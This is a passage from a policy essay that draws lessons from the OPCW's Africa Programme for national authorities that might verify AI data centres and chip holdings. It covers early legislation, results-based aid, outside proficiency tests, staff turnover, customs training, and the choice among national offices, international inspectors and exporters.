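An African government that wanted to register its AI data centres would start roughly where many National Authorities were in 2008, with few specialists, more urgent priorities and no law that covers the job. That similarity is the reason to look for lessons in the Africa Programme. But the programme is a single case without a comparison group, and no government has yet run the AI equivalent, so the lessons are guesses that may not carry over.

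### Earlier comparisons with the OPCW

Several groups have compared the OPCW with a possible AI body. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) studied five security agreements and concluded that an AI agreement would need strong verification. The paper's clearest evidence is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors. The Soviet Union belonged to it while employing more than 50,000 people in a secret weapons programme, and other governments learned the programme's scale from defectors. The paper also noted that the OPCW's help with peaceful chemistry gives governments a reason to belong, and suggested that an AI agreement could share safe applications in the same way.

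*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) cites the Convention as one model for a system that could halt very large training runs. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) draws on a database of 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties. It recommends a new organisation modelled on the OPCW, especially in its dealings with industry, which would monitor computing remotely and send inspectors when something looked wrong. The article came out of a two-day research event, so it is an early sketch.

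These comparisons mostly cover the central organisation's powers, votes and inspectors. Wasil and colleagues discuss the National Authority in one sentence. The Africa Programme's record is more useful for understanding what happens in the ministries and ports of a country with few specialists, which the comparisons leave open.

### Pass a law early

Without a law, officials cannot demand records or enter a building, and the OPCW has named this gap as an obstacle since 2014. States without laws also communicate less with the OPCW, which reports that 9 of the 27 states worldwide with no law on record (a third) answered the Secretariat's yearly request for information in 2025, compared with 127 of the other 166 (about three-quarters). The missing law may not be the cause, though, because a ministry without the staff to answer requests probably also lacks the staff to draft a law.

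Putting the law first can mean a long wait. The number of African states with complete chemical laws rose by only two in nine years, and an AI authority that waited for its statute might do nothing for a decade. An early law may also cover the wrong things. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, points out that some AI systems gain new abilities by using more computing power when they answer a question, without a new training run. A statute that covered only training would miss these gains.

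The lesson still holds if the law is short. The law has to give inspectors a right of entry, require operators to keep records and hand them over, and penalise refusal. Regulations can cover details that change quickly, such as which chips count, and the Convention's initial measures already include a legal basis for making such regulations. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite the European Union's AI Act, under which the European Commission can update the computing threshold without a full parliamentary vote.

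A government negotiating with a handful of data-centre investors can write entry and record-keeping requirements into the land lease or the power contract, which is quicker than passing a law. This would hardly work for chemicals, because there are too many importers of solvents to negotiate with each one. Such a clause is only a stopgap until the law passes, since it binds only the company that signs it and a minister could quietly waive it.

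### Fund results instead of attendance

In the year to May 2025, the Africa Programme reported about 850 participants, and the number of African states with complete laws implementing the Convention stayed at 25.

A donor who switches to paying for results faces different problems. Trainers do not control parliaments, so they could do good work and still lose their funding. Governments would learn to report well, and the OPCW's count of laws has already risen and fallen because of changes in its own record-keeping. The money would also tend to go to the ministries that need it least, because a well-staffed office can deliver sooner.

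The same advice appears in other fields. Wilton Park's *Cooperation, assistance and capacity building*, which covers aid under the Arms Trade Treaty (the agreement on sales of conventional weapons), recommends that donors track and measure assistance "to demonstrate their impact". That wording implies that there is an impact to demonstrate, but donors should be equally prepared to find none.

A sensible version of results-based funding would cover salaries and basic equipment unconditionally, and tie the rest to results within the national authority's control. For AI, a donor could measure the share of imported AI servers whose serial numbers are on the national register, and the number of mismatches with the exporter's list that the authority has explained. The exporting country could check both against its own sales records, so a government could not improve its score just by reporting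 better numbers.

### Use outside examinations

The OPCW's proficiency tests showed Algeria's forensic laboratory improving until it qualified, then failing a year later, but the OPCW's narrative reports mentioned only the success. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) makes the related point that AI developers' reports on themselves do not replace outside oversight.

A test of chemical analysts works because somebody knows what went into the sample. The hard questions about AI cannot be tested this way, because nobody can prepare a model with a known amount of danger for officials to measure. An examination that covered only the easy questions might reassure people more than it should.

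This objection is weaker for a host state, because most of its tasks are the easy ones. An examiner could put 200 old servers in a room and give the officials an inventory with ten wrong serial numbers. Two could be non-working replicas with convincing labels, as in the Super Micro case. The officials would list any mismatches, and the examiner would mark the list. The officials should lose marks for false alarms, as in the chemical tests.

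The exercise needs no expertise in advanced AI, and a country could take part before it hosted any large sites. The examiner should also pick the candidates at random, so that the office cannot send only its best people. This lesson has the best evidence of the five.

### Plan for staff who leave

The OPCW has repeatedly named staff turnover as a problem for National Authorities. The harm depends on how often staff leave.

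Suppose an AI authority has six posts, fills every vacancy at once and needs 18 months to train a new person. A post has a trained holder only if nobody has left it in the past 18 months. If a quarter of the staff leave each year, the chance of that is 0.75 to the power of 1.5, or 0.65, so about four of the six are trained at any time. If half leave each year, the chance is 0.35 and about two are trained. (This assumes that newcomers are as likely to leave as veterans.)

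| Invented authority with six posts | Trained staff if a quarter leave each year | Trained staff if half leave each year |
|---|---|---|
| Training takes 18 months, vacancies filled at once | 3.9 | 2.1 |
| Training takes 18 months, each vacancy lasts six months | 3.4 | 1.6 |
| Training takes six months, vacancies filled at once | 5.2 | 4.2 |

At the higher rate of turnover, the authority would need eleven posts to have four trained people. For the same wage bill, it could instead raise the pay of its original six staff by about 80 per cent, which might persuade some of them to stay. Turnover affects small offices most, and if half the staff left each year, an office of three would have nobody trained for more than a quarter of the time.

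When trained staff leave, their office can be left with nobody who knows what to show inspectors, even if their skills are still used elsewhere. A chemist who moves to another ministry still works for the same government, and a former official who becomes a compliance manager at a data centre may keep better records there than her predecessor did. But she also knows where the checks on her new employer are weak.

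Private employers are likely to make the problem worse in AI than in chemistry. Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that OPCW and nuclear inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at the leading AI companies earn $500,000 to $3 million. No government could match the companies' pay. Those engineers would be the ones judging an advanced model, but an official who checks serial numbers in Nairobi is more likely to leave for a bank, a telephone company or the data centre itself, where the pay gap is probably much smaller.

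The last row of the table suggests a cheaper remedy for staff turnover than higher pay. Checking an inventory probably takes weeks to learn, while reading an operator's logs takes far longer, so an authority that split the two jobs could still use people who stay only a year or two. Wasil and colleagues also think that technical staff may prefer an institution that does more than police others. An authority that also helped local universities get computing time might keep its engineers longer. The lesson about keeping trained staff applies to AI, and it matters more there than it did for chemicals.

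### Train customs officers

The case for customs training rests more on reasoning than on results. A shipment passes an official at the border, so a skilled officer should catch what a paper system misses. But the OPCW's yearly reports do not measure whether its courses help officers catch more.

AI chips are also easier to trace from the seller's end. Scheduled chemicals come from many suppliers under many trade names, but only a few companies make the most advanced chips, each chip has a serial number, and the seller of 2,000 processors knows who bought them. Most African customs officers would never see a shipment like that. Training thousands of officers for a few shipments a year would waste money, and they would forget the training before they needed it.

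Customs officers could be more useful for checking servers that leave the country than those that arrive. A smuggler has an interest in moving chips to a forbidden destination through a country where nobody checks, and the manufacturer may not know where the chips go after the first buyer.

The lesson therefore generally does not apply to AI verification. A government could train a small team for the ports and airports that handle most of its electronics. Everyone else would need only a standing order to send the serial numbers of any costly server shipment to the register.

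### Where chemicals and computers differ

Few African states have had much chemical industry to inspect, so their work under the Convention has mostly consisted of laws and trade reports. AI verification would instead centre on inspecting data centres. A country might have two or three large ones, each worth hundreds of millions of dollars and often foreign-owned. Officials could know every operator by name, which would make the job smaller. But the operator's engineers would usually know far more than the officials, and the logs might be kept at a headquarters on another continent. A Kenyan official would then depend on the owner's home government, as she never did with a local ink maker.

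The number and size of the sites depend on where a treaty sets its threshold. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would ban holding more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside monitored facilities. Sixteen chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, which a large bank or a university could afford. Under that rule, the authority's work would look much more like chemical control, with many small owners who may not know the rule exists.

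Most of the Convention's routine work concerns substances with civilian uses, such as thiodiglycol, which goes into ink far more often than into mustard gas. Andersson Sundén and colleagues therefore overstate the difference in what inspectors look for when they contrast sarin, which they say has no civilian use, with chips that can train a medical model or help to make a cyberweapon. Chemists still have one large advantage, because they can test what is in a drum, whereas an inspector looking at a rack of machines cannot see what they computed last month and has to rely on records.

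According to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, the Convention's 1997 procedures largely still work, while AI abilities change every 6 to 24 months. The chemical record suggests that many governments cannot keep up even with slow change. Five years after the OPCW's members added new nerve agents to the Convention's list, most African members had still not confirmed that their laws covered the new agents. If an AI treaty revised its list of chips every two years and a country had copied that list into its statute, the statute would almost always be out of date. This is another reason to put only the lasting powers in the law.

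Investment in data centres could make governments keener to build an authority, because American export rules already favour data centres whose operators can account for their chips, and a minister who can show where every processor went has something to offer in a negotiation. It could also make governments warier, because several African countries are courting the same few investors and none wants to be the only one with inspectors.

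Investors' fears of inspections may be larger than the actual harm. In the 1990s American drug companies lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention because they feared for their trade secrets, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. But GAO's *Arms Control* (2000), testimony by the US Congress's audit office, reported that the first seven American companies to undergo chemical inspections had generally been able to protect their confidential information. That is a small sample, and those companies had help from a well-staffed government.

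A data centre also holds more sensitive information than a solvent plant. Daley warns that harmless-looking figures, such as how many chips are available or when they break down, can reveal how fast a company or a country is working, and that better AI will make such inferences easier. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, is more hopeful and expects new tools to let outsiders check compliance without seeing secrets. Until those tools have a track record, investors will probably object to the checks, and the minister will hear their objections long before seeing any benefit from the authority. So the minister will probably be too wary to accept the checks unless the supply of chips depends on them.

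Fear of AI will not be enough to get laws passed either. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on a possible treaty, argues that people do not yet see AI as dangerous in the way they see chemical weapons. Even against chemical weapons, which almost everyone condemns, 27 African states still lack a complete law. Someone who wants an AI law from ministers in those states would do better to talk about access to chips.

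### National offices, international inspectors, or companies and exporters

The United States offers supporters of national authorities a working example. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) hosts and escorts OPCW teams when they visit American plants and helps companies prepare, according to the bureau's *Lessons learned from industry inspections*. BIS also enforces the export rules on AI chips. Foreign inspectors arriving in Casablanca would likewise need someone who can get them into the site and retrieve customs records.

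There is also a fairness argument. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) warns that, without their own institutions, developing countries could end up with verification equipment they can use but not govern.

The main argument against such offices is their record. After more than 17 years of the Africa Programme, over half of Africa's members still lacked complete laws. National regulators may also have little desire to enforce a treaty. *Local Detours on a Narrow Path* notes that Chinese regulators can lack the independence or incentives to uphold even national law consistently. An African regulator would face the same difficulty if its government were a partner in the data centre. At nuclear plants in China, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) works alongside the national bodies and carries out its own inspections.

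International inspection would need far fewer people than national offices. Suppose, again as an invented example, that Africa had ten sites large enough to inspect and that a team of three spent a week at each of them every year. That comes to 30 weeks of work, which is less than one inspector's year, before travel and preparation. Ten national offices of six would need 60 posts. Turnover would also do less harm. Andersson Sundén and colleagues say the OPCW's seven-year limit on service drives expertise away, but an inspector who stays all seven years and trains for 18 months is fully trained for 79 per cent of that time. That is a higher share than in either version of the six-post authority with the same training.

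A neutral team's findings are also harder to dismiss as politics. In Andersson Sundén and colleagues' database, multilateral treaties use inspectors from an international institution 47 per cent of the time, against 5 per cent for treaties between two parties. These figures show what negotiators choose, but not whether international inspectors work better. International institutions also use remote monitoring eight or nine times as often as states that inspect each other. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that the fences and cameras already in place at data centres would probably be enough to monitor chips going in and out, if inspectors could share control of that equipment.

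But all this needs a treaty, which does not exist, and governments willing to act on what inspectors find. The OPCW suspended Syria's privileges in 2021, but Russia's support for Syria then blocked tougher measures in the UN Security Council (Wasil 2024, *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?*). Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose that unusual computing activity automatically trigger an inspection, so that no government has to accuse another. That might get inspectors to the site, but it would not make it easier to punish a powerful state's ally.

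Inspectors would also have trouble finding a site that nobody had declared. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes examining what suppliers of specialised data-centre parts have published or can disclose. But a visiting team has no right to the host country's own records unless local law gives it one.

The third answer is to leave the work with operators and exporting states. They already have the records, the staff and the money, and no African parliament has to vote. Al Ramiah and colleagues compare this approach to payroll tax, which employers take out of wages before workers receive them. A tax office can deal far more easily with one employer than with a thousand employees, and very few companies make advanced chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* also mentions the Financial Action Task Force, whose members adopt common rules against money laundering and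 review one another's compliance without a formal treaty. That comparison is limited because banks handle most money, while a company that runs chips in its own building has no intermediary to report on it.

Companies would then be reporting on themselves. Exporting states can count only what their own firms sell, so American records would not include a site that runs on Huawei's processors. The system could also change with an election in another country. The United States left the nuclear deal with Iran two years after it took effect, and an African government that relied on Washington for all its checks would have no say if American export rules changed just as suddenly.

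For the next few years only the third approach can do much, because parts of it are already in force. Daley likewise expects laboratories, cloud providers, chip makers and export authorities to carry out much of any future agreement. They cannot easily find out from abroad whether the declared chips are still in the building or whether there are undeclared ones nearby. Checking this calls for a national office with a narrow job. It would keep a list of large sites, hold copies of the import and electricity records, and have the legal power to enter sites with foreign experts when needed. A licence fee on each large data centre could pay for the office, whereas fees from a few solvent importers could never have paid for a national chemical weapons authority.

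Such an office might need only two or three people, and turnover does the most damage in offices that small. Neighbouring states could reduce the risk by sharing specialists, much as the OPCW's East African project built a common pool of instructors in Uganda. If Kenya's only trained officer left for a job at the data centre, an official from Kampala who knows how to spot a replica server could spend a week in Nairobi.
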